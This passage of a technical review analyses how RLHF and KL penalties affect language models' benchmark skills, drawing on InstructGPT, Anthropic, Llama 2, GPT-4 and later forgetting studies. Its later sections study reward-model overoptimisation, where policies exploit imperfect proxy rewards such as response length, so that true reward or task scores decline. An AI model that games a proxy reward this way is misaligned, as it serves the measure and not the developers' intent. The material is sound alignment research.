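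All the PPO prompts came from customers using OpenAI's models through its API, and they covered a variety of tasks unevenly. Among the reward model's prompts, which had a similar mix, 45.6% were requests for open-ended text and only 2.6% were questions about a supplied passage. Translation had no category of its own, and over 96% of the data was in English.

Protecting old skills was not the stated purpose of the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added it to limit overoptimisation of the reward model. When early runs lost ground on reading-comprehension tests, they brought in a separate remedy, the pretraining mix, and called the combination PPO-ptx. It maximises

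average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ × average of log π(x), over pretraining texts x

where γ (gamma), the pretraining coefficient, was 27.8. For every PPO episode the team used eight pretraining examples from GPT-3's original training data, or about two million in all.

The extra term is a KL penalty in disguise. If D is the distribution of pretraining text, then

average of log π(x) over D = −KL(D ‖ π) − H(D)

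where H(D), the entropy of the text, does not depend on the policy. Raising the average therefore lowers a forward KL from the pretraining text to the policy. So PPO-ptx limits drift in two places: on customers' prompts through β, and on pretraining text through γ. The InstructGPT results cast doubt on a KL budget that covers the training prompts alone, which is narrower than a doubt about KL as a measure.

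### What happened to the test scores

The 175-billion-parameter models had these few-shot scores:

| Test | Task | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | Questions about a passage | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (F1) | Passage questions that need counting or arithmetic | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| QuAC (F1) | A series of questions about a passage | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 | 46.99 |
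| French to English (BLEU) | Translation | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| WSC (%) | Which noun a pronoun refers to | 79.8 | 77.9 | 65.4 | 78.8 |
| HellaSwag (%) | The most plausible continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (%) | Whether a statement follows from a passage | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| SST (%) | Positive or negative sentiment | 94.4 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 93.8 |

F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the right one, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. With PPO alone, the model scored below GPT-3 on six of the eight tests. It lost almost 18 points on SQuADv2, and its BLEU score fell by a third. SQuADv2 has nearly 12,000 questions, so sampling noise can't explain a drop that large. WSC has only 104 questions, so its 14-point drop amounts to about 15 questions. RTE is also small, with 277 questions, but its score rose by almost ten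 points under PPO and by more with the pretraining mix.

PPO-ptx recovered about three quarters of the lost score on DROP and translation and nearly all of it on WSC. On SQuADv2, QuAC and HellaSwag, it scored higher than GPT-3. The team tried out the pretraining mix mainly on SQuADv2 and DROP, so the recoveries on the other tests are good evidence that it works more widely. Adding the mix changed the contractors' preferences little.

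"Missing from the training data" is at best a rough description of the skills the model lost. Translation fits, since scores fell and the prompts contained little of it. News summarisation fits too, since customers did ask for it and the score rose from 0.196 for GPT-3 to 0.227 under PPO (on ROUGE-L, another overlap measure). But questions about a passage were rare in the prompts, not missing, and scores fell on all three tests of that skill. RTE scores improved, although deciding what follows from a passage was hardly a common request.

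The results fit better when the tests are sorted by whether the model writes its answer or is scored on fixed options. On SQuADv2, DROP, QuAC, WSC and translation, the model has to write its answer, and all five scores fell below GPT-3's under PPO, with both zero-shot and few-shot prompts. On HellaSwag, RTE and SST, the evaluators compared the probabilities that the model gave to fixed options. HellaSwag fell by three or four points, SST held steady or rose slightly, and RTE rose. PPO may therefore have changed how the model words an answer more than what it can work out. Extra words lower an F1 score, so a seven-word sentence that contains the right three-word answer scores 60%. Wording is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because scores also fell with few-shot prompts, which show the model the expected form, and on WSC, where the scoring tolerates extra words.

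### Losses from before reinforcement learning

For the 175-billion-parameter models, the change in score from GPT-3 to PPO splits at the SFT model as follows:

| Test | Prompt | GPT-3 to SFT | SFT to PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | Zero-shot | −6.63 | −13.99 |
| SQuADv2 | Few-shot | −3.85 | −13.95 |
| DROP | Zero-shot | −11.74 | −2.71 |
| DROP | Few-shot | +0.58 | −8.07 |
| QuAC | Zero-shot | +2.67 | −10.70 |
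| QuAC | Few-shot | +3.39 | −12.77 |
| French to English | Zero-shot | −2.02 | −12.74 |
| French to English | Few-shot | −4.86 | −8.49 |

Most of the harm came after SFT, but zero-shot DROP was the one large exception. GPT-3 scored 27.53, the SFT model 15.79 and the PPO model 13.08. About four fifths of that loss occurred during SFT, so a developer who tracked only the KL from the SFT model would have missed most of it.

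With four example passages in the prompt, however, the SFT model did slightly better than GPT-3 on DROP. SFT seems to have made the model less likely to answer in the expected form without reducing its ability to find the answer. Mixing in pretraining data didn't reverse this, as PPO-ptx scored only 15.23 on zero-shot DROP.

The split by stage is complicated because the SFT model in these tables was not the reference policy. That SFT model trained on the contractors' examples for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. The policy started from a different model, which trained for two epochs with 10% pretraining data mixed in, and the default KL penalty measured distance from that starting model. The published scores don't include the starting model.

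The policy may have started reinforcement learning with much higher scores than the 16-epoch model's. Ouyang and colleagues report that in a longer PPO-ptx run at 1.3 billion parameters, the policy began above GPT-3 on both DROP and SQuADv2. The 16-epoch model of the same size scored 46.62 on few-shot SQuADv2, far below GPT-3's 58.86. If the policy had lost little or nothing before reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning caused more of the decline than the last column of the table suggests, at least in the small models.

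### The two sweeps

The case against relying on KL comes from two experiments on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which was tested on SQuADv2 and DROP. In one, Ouyang and colleagues varied γ, the weight on the pretraining loss, and the scores recovered when it was 20 or more. The reward on held-out prompts fell as γ rose, but the contractors' ratings hardly changed. A γ of 27.8 worked reasonably well at all three model sizes.

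In the other, they removed the pretraining mix and raised β. Even at 2.0, 100 times the default, neither score fully recovered, and the reward on held-out prompts dropped sharply. They conclude that the "pretraining data distribution is critical" for undoing the regressions and keeping the pretrained model's capabilities.

A third experiment shows that developers have little room to raise β. With the pretraining mix switched on, people rated the models highest when β was around 0.01 to 0.02, and poorly when it was 0 or 2.0. The best setting for users was thus about a hundredth of 2.0, a value that had still failed to restore the scores. The poor ratings at β = 0 also show that PPO-ptx does not make the KL penalty redundant.

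The recovery under the pretraining mix has limits of its own. At 1.3 billion parameters, it appears in the few-shot scores and not the zero-shot ones:

| SQuADv2 (F1) | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, few-shot | 58.86 | 48.11 | 58.33 |
| 1.3B, zero-shot | 51.97 | 45.37 | 45.46 |
| 6B, few-shot | 62.33 | 52.34 | 63.78 |
| 6B, zero-shot | 58.66 | 47.42 | 47.23 |
| 175B, few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
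| 175B, zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |

Only the largest model recovered much of its zero-shot score, which is measured without examples in the prompt. On DROP, the mix also did little for the two smaller models, leaving their zero-shot scores unchanged or slightly lower.

The benefit of the pretraining mix also did not last indefinitely. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model with the mix for 512,000 episodes, twice the usual length, using three random seeds. The scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below. The decline was small, but it occurred with β and γ at their default values throughout, which suggests that no fixed pair of coefficients guarantees that scores will hold. The amount of pretraining text also mattered, since the model's prediction loss on such text often rose during training when there were four pretraining examples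 per episode instead of eight.

Mixing in pretraining data has drawbacks. It doubled training time, although the whole PPO-ptx run for the largest model still took under 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. It can also reduce the gains from RLHF. On TruthfulQA, an automatic judge rated 19.3% of the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3's answers as both true and informative. PPO raised this to 52.4%, but PPO-ptx raised it only to 28.5%. At 175 billion parameters the gap was much smaller, with 75.2% for PPO and 68.9% for PPO-ptx. Pretraining text contains many popular misconceptions, and a model that trains on it again will presumably keep more of them.

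### What the KL sweep leaves open

The sweep over β is weaker evidence than its usual summary suggests, mainly because its horizontal axis is a setting. To see what β of 2.0 should have done, consider the exchange rate between reward and distance. At the default of 0.02, one extra unit of reward pays for 50 nats of KL. At 2.0 it pays for half a nat. If the rewards of the reference model's responses followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the optimal policy would be

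σ² / (2β²)

nats away from the reference. With σ = 1 and β = 2, that is an eighth of a nat per response. (OpenAI shifted the reward so that the contractors' examples averaged zero, but did not fix its spread, so σ = 1 is only an illustration.)

A policy that close to GPT-3 on customers' prompts, yet still clearly worse at SQuADv2, would strongly support the claim that limiting KL on the training prompts protects behaviour only on those prompts, but the runs may have ended much further away. In this sweep, the KL penalty measured distance from the pretrained GPT-3, while the policy presumably started from a fine-tuned model, as in the other runs. A strong penalty therefore had to undo the fine-tuning within the usual 500 batches, using noisy one-sample KL estimates. The drop in reward could mean that the policy was moving back towards GPT-3 or that the run had gone wrong, and we would need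 the realised KL to distinguish the two.

Measuring KL from GPT-3 gives the penalty its best chance of preserving benchmark scores, since returning all the way to GPT-3 would restore every score. But in normal RLHF, the penalty can at most return the policy to the SFT model, along with any losses that SFT caused. Ouyang and colleagues report similar results with the fine-tuned starting model as the reference, which partly addresses this difference, but they mention it in a single sentence and don't publish the scores.

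Another weakness is that the β sweep covers only the smallest model size, where the few-shot DROP score had fallen by less than four points under default PPO. The team checked its choice of γ at 6 and 175 billion parameters but did not publish a matching sweep of β. Scores on the two tests had also regressed in early runs, which makes the tests reasonable for finding a remedy but provides little evidence about skills that a moderate penalty might have kept intact.

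Even if we take the sweep at face value, "does not fully recover" allows for a partial recovery. A stronger penalty was not enough on these tests, but it may still have helped. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) describes such a partial benefit from raising the coefficient between 0.05 and 0.2.

The γ sweep could still be consistent with the forgetting law, because the pretraining mix may have worked by keeping the policy closer to where it started. The reward fell as γ rose, which hints that the policy moved less far. The mix evidently steadied training as well, since PPO without it diverged at learning rates above about 8 × 10⁻⁶ and PPO-ptx was less sensitive to the learning rate. If the PPO-ptx models had a smaller forward KL on customers' prompts than the plain PPO models, their better scores would fit Shenfeld and colleagues' curve. If the KL was the same, the curve would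 be wrong for RLHF. OpenAI had the models to plot both sweeps against realised forward and reverse KL, which would have largely settled the question.

Finally, some of the recovery may have been new learning. PPO-ptx beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag by about three points, which preserving existing skills can't explain alone. Two million more examples are a small addition to GPT-3's pretraining, but a run with the pretraining updates and no PPO would show how much they contribute.

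Despite these gaps, OpenAI's conclusion holds up well as practical advice. In 2022, a developer could restore most few-shot scores by mixing pretraining updates into RLHF, with little drop in human ratings, while raising the KL penalty to 100 times its usual strength fell short. The conclusion remains unproven as a claim about KL itself.

### Later versions of the argument

*Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on Alibaba's language models, comes closest to a contrary finding from a similar recipe. The Qwen developers used PPO with a β of 0.04, a normalised reward and a pretraining term. With their reward model, they found the KL penalty strong enough to counteract the alignment tax on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, though they did not extend this finding to code and mathematics. InstructGPT's penalty had failed on reading comprehension. The two values of β apply to different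 reward scales, and the Qwen developers do not give the realised KL for this finding, so the disagreement could come from how far the policy moved, the reward model or the tests. They agree with OpenAI that the pretraining term needs much more data than PPO does, and they add that too large a coefficient on it interferes with alignment.

In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply the same argument to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They argue that KL terms use data from the current task and so don't guarantee that the model keeps its broader knowledge. When they trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on reasoning problems alone, its score on LISA, a test of picking out regions of an image, fell from 65.13 to 57.58. Mixing in general data kept the score at about 65 or higher.

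This illustrates the worry but doesn't test it, because the reasoning-only run had no KL penalty. The only run with a penalty (β = 0.01) also included the general data. It scored 65.08 on LISA, against 65.18 for the same data mixture without the penalty, and 29.59 against 31.91 on a hard reasoning test. So the penalty didn't help when the general data was included, but we don't know whether it could have replaced that data. The loss was also narrow, since the reasoning-only model fell below the original on only two of the nine tests, and by less than a point on one of them.

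Other researchers have moved the KL penalty onto the data they want to protect. In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained on mathematics is then trained on chat, with a KL penalty on stored mathematics prompts but none on the chat data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a reason to use old data. Once an old skill has become rare in the model's own output, a batch of samples may contain no example of it, and replaying old data corrects this. For supervised fine-tuning, *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that replay alone cut forgetting about threefold and that replay with a KL penalty did best. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a forward KL penalty on replayed data led to the least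 forgetting, with ordinary next-word training on the same data only slightly behind. One would expect this near tie from the identity behind PPO-ptx, since next-word training on a text also minimises a forward KL.

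## The view that large models lose little at ordinary KL

Mixing pretraining data into RLHF is worthwhile only if RLHF would otherwise substantially reduce a model's capabilities. Soon after OpenAI described InstructGPT's regressions, Anthropic trained assistants with no pretraining mix and hardly any KL penalty. Its two largest models did at least as well as plain pretrained models on nearly every benchmark. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked whether alignment training compromises a large model's capabilities and answered "an almost-categorical no". If that holds generally, the dispute over KL budgets is mainly about small models.

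### Anthropic's results by size

The study covered seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Anthropic prepared its models by *context distillation* instead of the supervised stage that OpenAI used. The team put a prompt designed to elicit helpful, honest and harmless answers in front of ordinary text, and recorded the 52-billion-parameter model's most likely next tokens. They then trained models of every size to make the same predictions without the prompt. PPO started from these distilled models, so they served as the reference policy. The reward came from a model trained on crowdworkers' choices between responses.

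Bai and colleagues tested the trained models on MMLU, HellaSwag, two sets of school science questions from ARC, OpenBookQA (elementary science), Lambada (the last word of a passage) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). They plotted the scores but did not tabulate them, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size. Small models lost accuracy, which they call a severe alignment tax. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, mean accuracy rose with zero-shot prompts and stayed about the same with few-shot prompts. TriviaQA was the only benchmark that did not improve with zero-shot prompts at these sizes. They put the dividing line at about 10 billion parameters, but they tested no model between about 3 billion and 13 billion.

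RLHF raised the large models' zero-shot scores but not their few-shot scores, which suggests that it helped in much the same way as worked examples, by making the models better at recognising what a question required. RLHF could then add little when the prompt already included examples. Some of the contrast between sizes may also come from the test format. Anthropic listed the possible answers in its multiple-choice prompts, which tended to help large models and hurt small ones, and Bai and colleagues warn that this makes the improvement with size look more sudden than it is.

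The benchmarks also leave out the skills that suffered most in InstructGPT, translation and answering questions about a passage. HellaSwag is one of the few tests in both studies. Under plain PPO, the largest InstructGPT model scored below GPT-3 on HellaSwag, while Anthropic's large models improved. But OpenAI's SFT model had scored even lower. Reinforcement learning may have raised the score in both studies, and OpenAI's net loss may have come from a supervised stage that Anthropic didn't have.

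A separate programming experiment bears on the claim that RLHF endangers skills missing from its training data, since the crowdworkers' conversations contained hardly any code. Anthropic gave its usual RLHF training to models already fine-tuned on Python and tested them on HumanEval. The small models got worse, but the larger ones improved. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the team tried ten combinations of sampling settings before and after RLHF and compared the best results. The RLHF version scored higher whether it had one attempt at each problem or 100. The gains were modest, and prompting the original code model with a couple of coding examples worked slightly better.

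RLHF did make the models worse at predicting answers from the programming site Stack Overflow, an ability they had learned in pretraining. They assigned lower probability to both popular and unpopular answers, although they became better at telling the two apart. Bai and colleagues attribute the lower probabilities to training on a different objective. Such a change affects benchmark accuracy only if it changes which answer the model gives.

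To explain why the small models did so much worse, Bai and colleagues point to earlier findings that larger networks forget less, but they also note a problem with their own comparison. Almost all the preference data came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. Text from a much smaller model looks quite different, so the reward model had to score responses unlike those it had learned from. Small models were also harder to train stably. Training length favours their interpretation, though, because the larger models generally trained for longer and still lost less.

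### A penalty with almost no force

Bai and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's, though the two reward scales may differ. KL was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward for a response. On Anthropic's reward scale, a gap of 0.1 between two responses corresponds to a predicted 52.5% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring one. Bai and colleagues thought that the penalty had very little effect during most of training and "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

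A ceiling of 100 nats is too high to show much about how far the models moved from the reference policy. Responses in these runs had at most 128 tokens, so 100 nats would average at least 0.78 nats per token, and each token would typically be more than twice as probable as under the reference policy. For comparison, Ziegler and colleagues had aimed for 6 or 10 nats per response. Bai and colleagues do not list the KL of each model they benchmarked, so "ordinary KL" could mean a few nats or several dozen.

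### Reward and the square root of KL

Bai and colleagues found that reward was nearly linear in the square root of KL for much of training, and the lines for different model sizes were roughly parallel. Their explanation is that a small change in the policy changes the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but changes the KL in proportion to the square of that size.

To see why, write the new policy for a given prompt as

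π(y) = π₀(y) × (1 + ε h(y))

Here h(y) is positive for responses that training makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely, and ε is the size of the change. The average of h over the reference policy's responses must be zero, so that the probabilities still sum to one. With r(y) for the reward and all averages taken over the reference policy's responses,

change in average reward = ε × average of h(y) r(y)

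KL(π ‖ π₀) ≈ ½ ε² × average of h(y)²

The KL has no term in ε alone because it is at its minimum, zero, when the two policies are identical, and a smooth function is flat at its minimum. The reward has no such reason to be flat there, since nobody had trained the starting model to maximise it. Eliminating ε gives

change in average reward ≈ ρσ √(2 KL)

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy and ρ is the correlation between h and the reward. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, a KL of 2 nats buys one unit of reward, and it takes 8 nats to buy two.

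Bai and colleagues take the straight line as a sign that most of RLHF stays in the region where changes are small, but the line could also be straight outside that region. If rewards are normally distributed, the optimal policies for the standard RLHF objective gain exactly σ√(2 KL) at any distance. At 10 nats, the probability of a whole response changes a lot, although the probability of each token may change only a little.

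The paper does not apply the relation to benchmarks, so what follows is an inference. If a benchmark score also varies smoothly with the policy, and training moves the policy in a fixed direction, the score should change in proportion to √KL. A KL budget would then be a weak way to protect skills, because cutting the KL to a quarter would only halve the change in score.

There is an important exception. Pretraining minimises prediction loss on ordinary text, so a pretrained model should be close to a minimum of that loss. Near a minimum, the term in ε almost vanishes and the harm grows with ε², which makes it proportional to KL itself. The two cases differ a great deal at small distances, as an invented example with a loss of 6 points at 40 nats shows:

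| KL (nats) | Loss if proportional to √KL | Loss if proportional to KL |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 3 points | 1.5 points |
| 2.5 | 1.5 points | 0.4 points |
| 0.4 | 0.6 points | 0.06 points |

Benchmark accuracy probably lies between these cases. A pretrained model is good at predicting text but far from its best at answering exam questions, so its accuracy can rise or fall to first order. A model can therefore gain on a benchmark as it moves away from its reference policy, as Anthropic's larger models did.

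### Llama 2's settings and missing scores

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) described in *LLAMA 2* how Meta trained chat models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. They set β to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. They ran PPO for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 responses each, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 responses in total, and used evaluations on held-out prompts to decide when to stop early. The paper does not report the realised KL.

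These coefficients probably did little to limit how far the models moved. Meta rescaled the rewards to a standard spread. If we again assume they were normally distributed with σ = 1, the optimal policy would be 5,000 nats from the reference at β = 0.01 and 20,000 nats at β = 0.005. Real runs stop far short of these distances, which suggests that the learning rate and early stopping mattered more than β.

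The KL penalty also applied only during PPO, the last stage of training. Before PPO, the models went through several rounds of rejection sampling, which here means fine-tuning on best-of-n responses. The 70-billion-parameter model generated all of these responses, including those used to train the smaller models, so any comparison between sizes would also compare on-policy with off-policy training.

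Nor does the main text contain the scores needed for such a comparison. It gives results on MMLU, mathematics, code and reading comprehension for the pretrained models but not for the chat models. The before-and-after comparisons are limited to truthfulness, toxicity and bias, which are closer to the targets of training than to its side effects. On TruthfulQA, the share of answers that were both true and informative changed as follows:

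| Model size | Pretrained | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 33.3% | 57.0% | +23.8 |
| 13B | 41.9% | 62.2% | +20.3 |
| 34B | 43.5% | 67.2% | +23.8 |
| 70B | 50.2% | 64.1% | +14.0 |

Even these gains can't be credited to RLHF alone, because the models were first fine-tuned on 27,540 examples written for that purpose, and the table doesn't give scores for the SFT models.

Touvron and colleagues did notice one regression. The third RLHF version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines, even though it had improved overall. Until then, each version had trained only on samples from the one before it. They report, without figures, that adding the best samples from all earlier versions solved the problem. Old data had also been the remedy for InstructGPT. Only the largest model did its own rejection sampling, so a model with 70 billion parameters evidently could lose an earlier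 ability.

### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains a more direct comparison. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams before and after RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's capability.

Individual exams moved much more than the average:

| Exam | Base model | After RLHF |
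|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| SAT Writing | 90.9% | 84.1% |

Chance could explain most of these changes. The SAT Writing section had 44 questions, so the 6.8-point fall represents three questions. The average is more reliable, and it supports the view that a large model loses little. But the report gives neither β nor the KL, and "after RLHF" means after all of post-training, so a loss in one stage could have cancelled a gain in another. OpenAI left out the free-response questions because its sampling method probably favoured the model that could follow instructions. That was fair, but InstructGPT had lost most on written answers.

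OpenAI did report one clear deterioration, in calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives an 80% probability are right 80% of the time. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the RLHF model less so, though it kept some of its calibration. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 96% were right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at similar confidence.

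Worse calibration alongside steady accuracy suggests one reason why a large model can move some distance from the reference policy without losing benchmark points. RLHF tends to concentrate probability on responses that were already likely. On a test of gender bias, Bai and colleagues found that their RLHF models behaved much like the distilled models sampled at a temperature of about 0.6, which makes the most likely tokens more likely still. If a model splits its probability 70 to 30 between two tokens, sampling at that temperature changes the split to about 80 to 20. The KL rises by 0.03 nats, and a hundred such choices would add up to almost 3 nats, but the more likely token would be the same in each, so a test that scores only the model's top choice would show no change.

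An unchanged average can also conceal losses that equal gains offset. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count the individual questions that a model answered correctly before post-training and wrongly after it. Some of these changes are only lucky guesses that didn't repeat. For questions with k options, they estimate that share as

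(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

and subtract it. For a model that scores 74% both times on four-option questions, the correction is about 2% of the questions. If 8% had gone from right to wrong and another 8% from wrong to right, the average would show no change, while the corrected measure would put forgetting at about 6%.

### Whether size is the cause

Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to almost 30 pairs of models on 12 benchmarks. Instruction tuning of the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families caused low to moderate forgetting, mostly on questions about culture and general knowledge, and larger models forgot less. This is the best recent support for the view, though the study covers whole post-training pipelines and doesn't report KL. When instruction-tuned models were then trained to reason on large datasets, however, no single factor, including size, explained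 how much they forgot. Harmon and colleagues also cite a study by Yun Luo and colleagues in which larger models forgot more over successive rounds of fine-tuning.

InstructGPT is the most awkward case for anyone who thinks that size protects a model. Its largest version had more than three times as many parameters as Anthropic's, yet it lost heavily under plain PPO. Within OpenAI's own experiment, the zero-shot loss on SQuADv2 grew with size, from 6.6 points at 1.3 billion parameters to 11.2 at 6 billion and 20.6 at 175 billion. The three projects differed in so many other respects that any of several causes could explain the conflict:

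| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistants | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 175B | 52B | 70B |
| Training before PPO | SFT | Context distillation | SFT and rejection sampling |
| Reward model | One of 6B for all sizes | Up to 52B | Separate models for helpfulness and safety |
| KL coefficient | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.01 or 0.005 |
| Realised KL | Not published | Typically under 100 nats | Not published |
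| Skills compared before and after | Reading, translation, common sense | Science, trivia, common sense, code | Truthfulness, toxicity, bias |

Results from later small models also cast doubt on the supposed threshold of 10 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter Llama lost almost nothing under GRPO. However, its reward came from a program that checked answers, and it probably started with far more skill than a model of that size had in 2022. For SFT, Shenfeld and colleagues found much the same trade-off between learning and forgetting in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

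Models of about the same size can also respond very differently to the same method. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) describes an adapter, a small set of extra layers trained on a reward, whose strength the user can adjust. Raising the strength from 0 to 2 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on the mathematics test GSM8K from 82.2 to 65.5, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 57.0 to 54.7. On MMLU, Qwen lost two points and Llama none. Qwen may have moved further from its reference policy than Llama did, since the same strength setting can produce different KL divergences in different models. Qwen also started with a much higher GSM8K score, so it had more room to fall.

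If the tax is measured as lost variety instead of lost accuracy, the larger model can lose the most. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) tested how often ten answers to the same question all had the same meaning. They did on 28.5% of questions for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, but on only 1.0% for its base version. The rate was 1.0% for the aligned 7-billion-parameter Mistral and 5.5% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Because this comparison includes only one size from each family, the differences could easily come from how each developer trained its models rather than from size.

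Few studies have directly measured how the alignment tax varies with model size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews how various alignment problems change as models grow. For the alignment tax, the evidence on size was still Anthropic's 2022 results and an earlier study of prompting, in which the loss on Lambada did not depend on size. Canale proposes bringing models of every size to the same level of safety and then measuring how much capability each has lost. This would be fairer than applying one recipe to all of them, because the same recipe can move a small model and a large one by quite different amounts. In experiments on models of up to 72 billion parameters, Canale measured how much corrective training each size needed, and counted a correction as successful only if MMLU stayed within two points of its starting value.

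## Does the loss depend on distance moved or on the reward pursued?

When RLHF makes a model worse at some tasks, a developer can train for less time to keep the policy closer to the reference, or change the reward to move the policy in a different direction. Which works better depends on whether the loss comes from the distance moved or the reward pursued. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that KL determines forgetting, whatever the training algorithm. If that also holds for RLHF, models trained on different rewards should lie on the same curve of benchmark score against KL, whereas they should lie on different curves if the reward itself matters.

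In its strong form, the single-curve claim is that all benchmarks follow the same curve as KL increases. The weak form allows each benchmark its own curve, but holds that the curve is the same whichever reward is used. A single training run can disprove the strong form if benchmark scores drop by different amounts at the same checkpoint, since they are all measured at the same KL. Testing the weak form requires comparing at least two rewards at equal KL, and most RLHF studies report the KL penalty coefficient β rather than the KL itself.

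### Curves of true reward against KL

The best-known curves in this area, from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), show reward rather than benchmark scores. The paper studies how the true reward changes when a policy optimises an imperfect proxy for it. Human judgements would have cost too much, so the team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team used most of the labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked both rewards.

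Let d be the square root of the reverse KL, in nats. The true reward R, measured from the starting policy, followed

best-of-n sampling: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so it can't be right for very small distances.

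Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Under reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(a/b − 1), so it is very sensitive to b. With invented constants a = 1 and b = 0.4, the true reward peaks at 1.8 after about 20 nats and falls to 0.8 by 100 nats. With b = 0.3, it is still rising at 100 nats, where it reaches 3.1. Gao and colleagues found that under reinforcement learning, a was about the same for all their proxies, while b shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. The same KL could therefore be safe with one reward model and harmful with another. Policy size mattered less, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

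With a single reward model, however, the true reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached, even when Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty. A stronger penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training earlier. It raised the proxy's score at a given KL, but produced no measurable gain in true reward. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

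Ordinary noise in the proxy doesn't explain why the true reward falls. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any gain in the proxy's score is a gain in true reward. The true reward therefore rises half as fast as the proxy's score but never falls. The observed fall must come from another kind of noise or from a different failure, such as the proxy misjudging responses unlike any it was trained on.

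Later work extends the curves to other methods and to the amount of preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward. The formula halves the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true reward M preference comparisons can buy:

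gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, and p is the fraction of possible responses relevant to a given prompt. With their largest dataset, of 300,000 comparisons, the limit would stop rising at about 13 nats if p were 1 and at about 9 if p were 0.01. Ten times as much data would raise either figure by only 2.3 nats. The theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent and normally distributed, which is a drastic simplification, but the square-root law fitted their experiments with an R² of 97% to 99%.

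### Rewards written by hand

A policy can earn more true reward and still get worse at other tasks. Kim and Seo (2024) show this in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* with a set of hand-written rewards. The simplest was the response's word count divided by 100. They then multiplied it by the share of three-word sequences that were unique and by a score for relevance to the question. Their full design used this product only for open-ended questions, and rewarded similarity to a reference answer for questions with a definite answer.

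They took the SFT model from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback, trained a copy of it on each reward with PPO, and tested the results on Super-NaturalInstructions (SuperNI), a large collection of language tasks scored with ROUGE-L. They also trained models on two learned reward models, UltraRM-13B and StarlingRM-34B:

| Reward | Win rate on AlpacaEval (%) | SuperNI (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
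| None (SFT model) | 23.2 | 34.9 |
| Length | 24.1 | 7.4 |
| Length and variety | 41.6 | 13.1 |
| Length, variety and relevance | 41.5 | 22.6 |
| Full design | 37.2 | 34.9 |
| Full design, question types assigned at random | 34.8 | 28.4 |
| UltraRM-13B | 34.1 | 28.8 |
| StarlingRM-34B | 44.0 | 17.3 |

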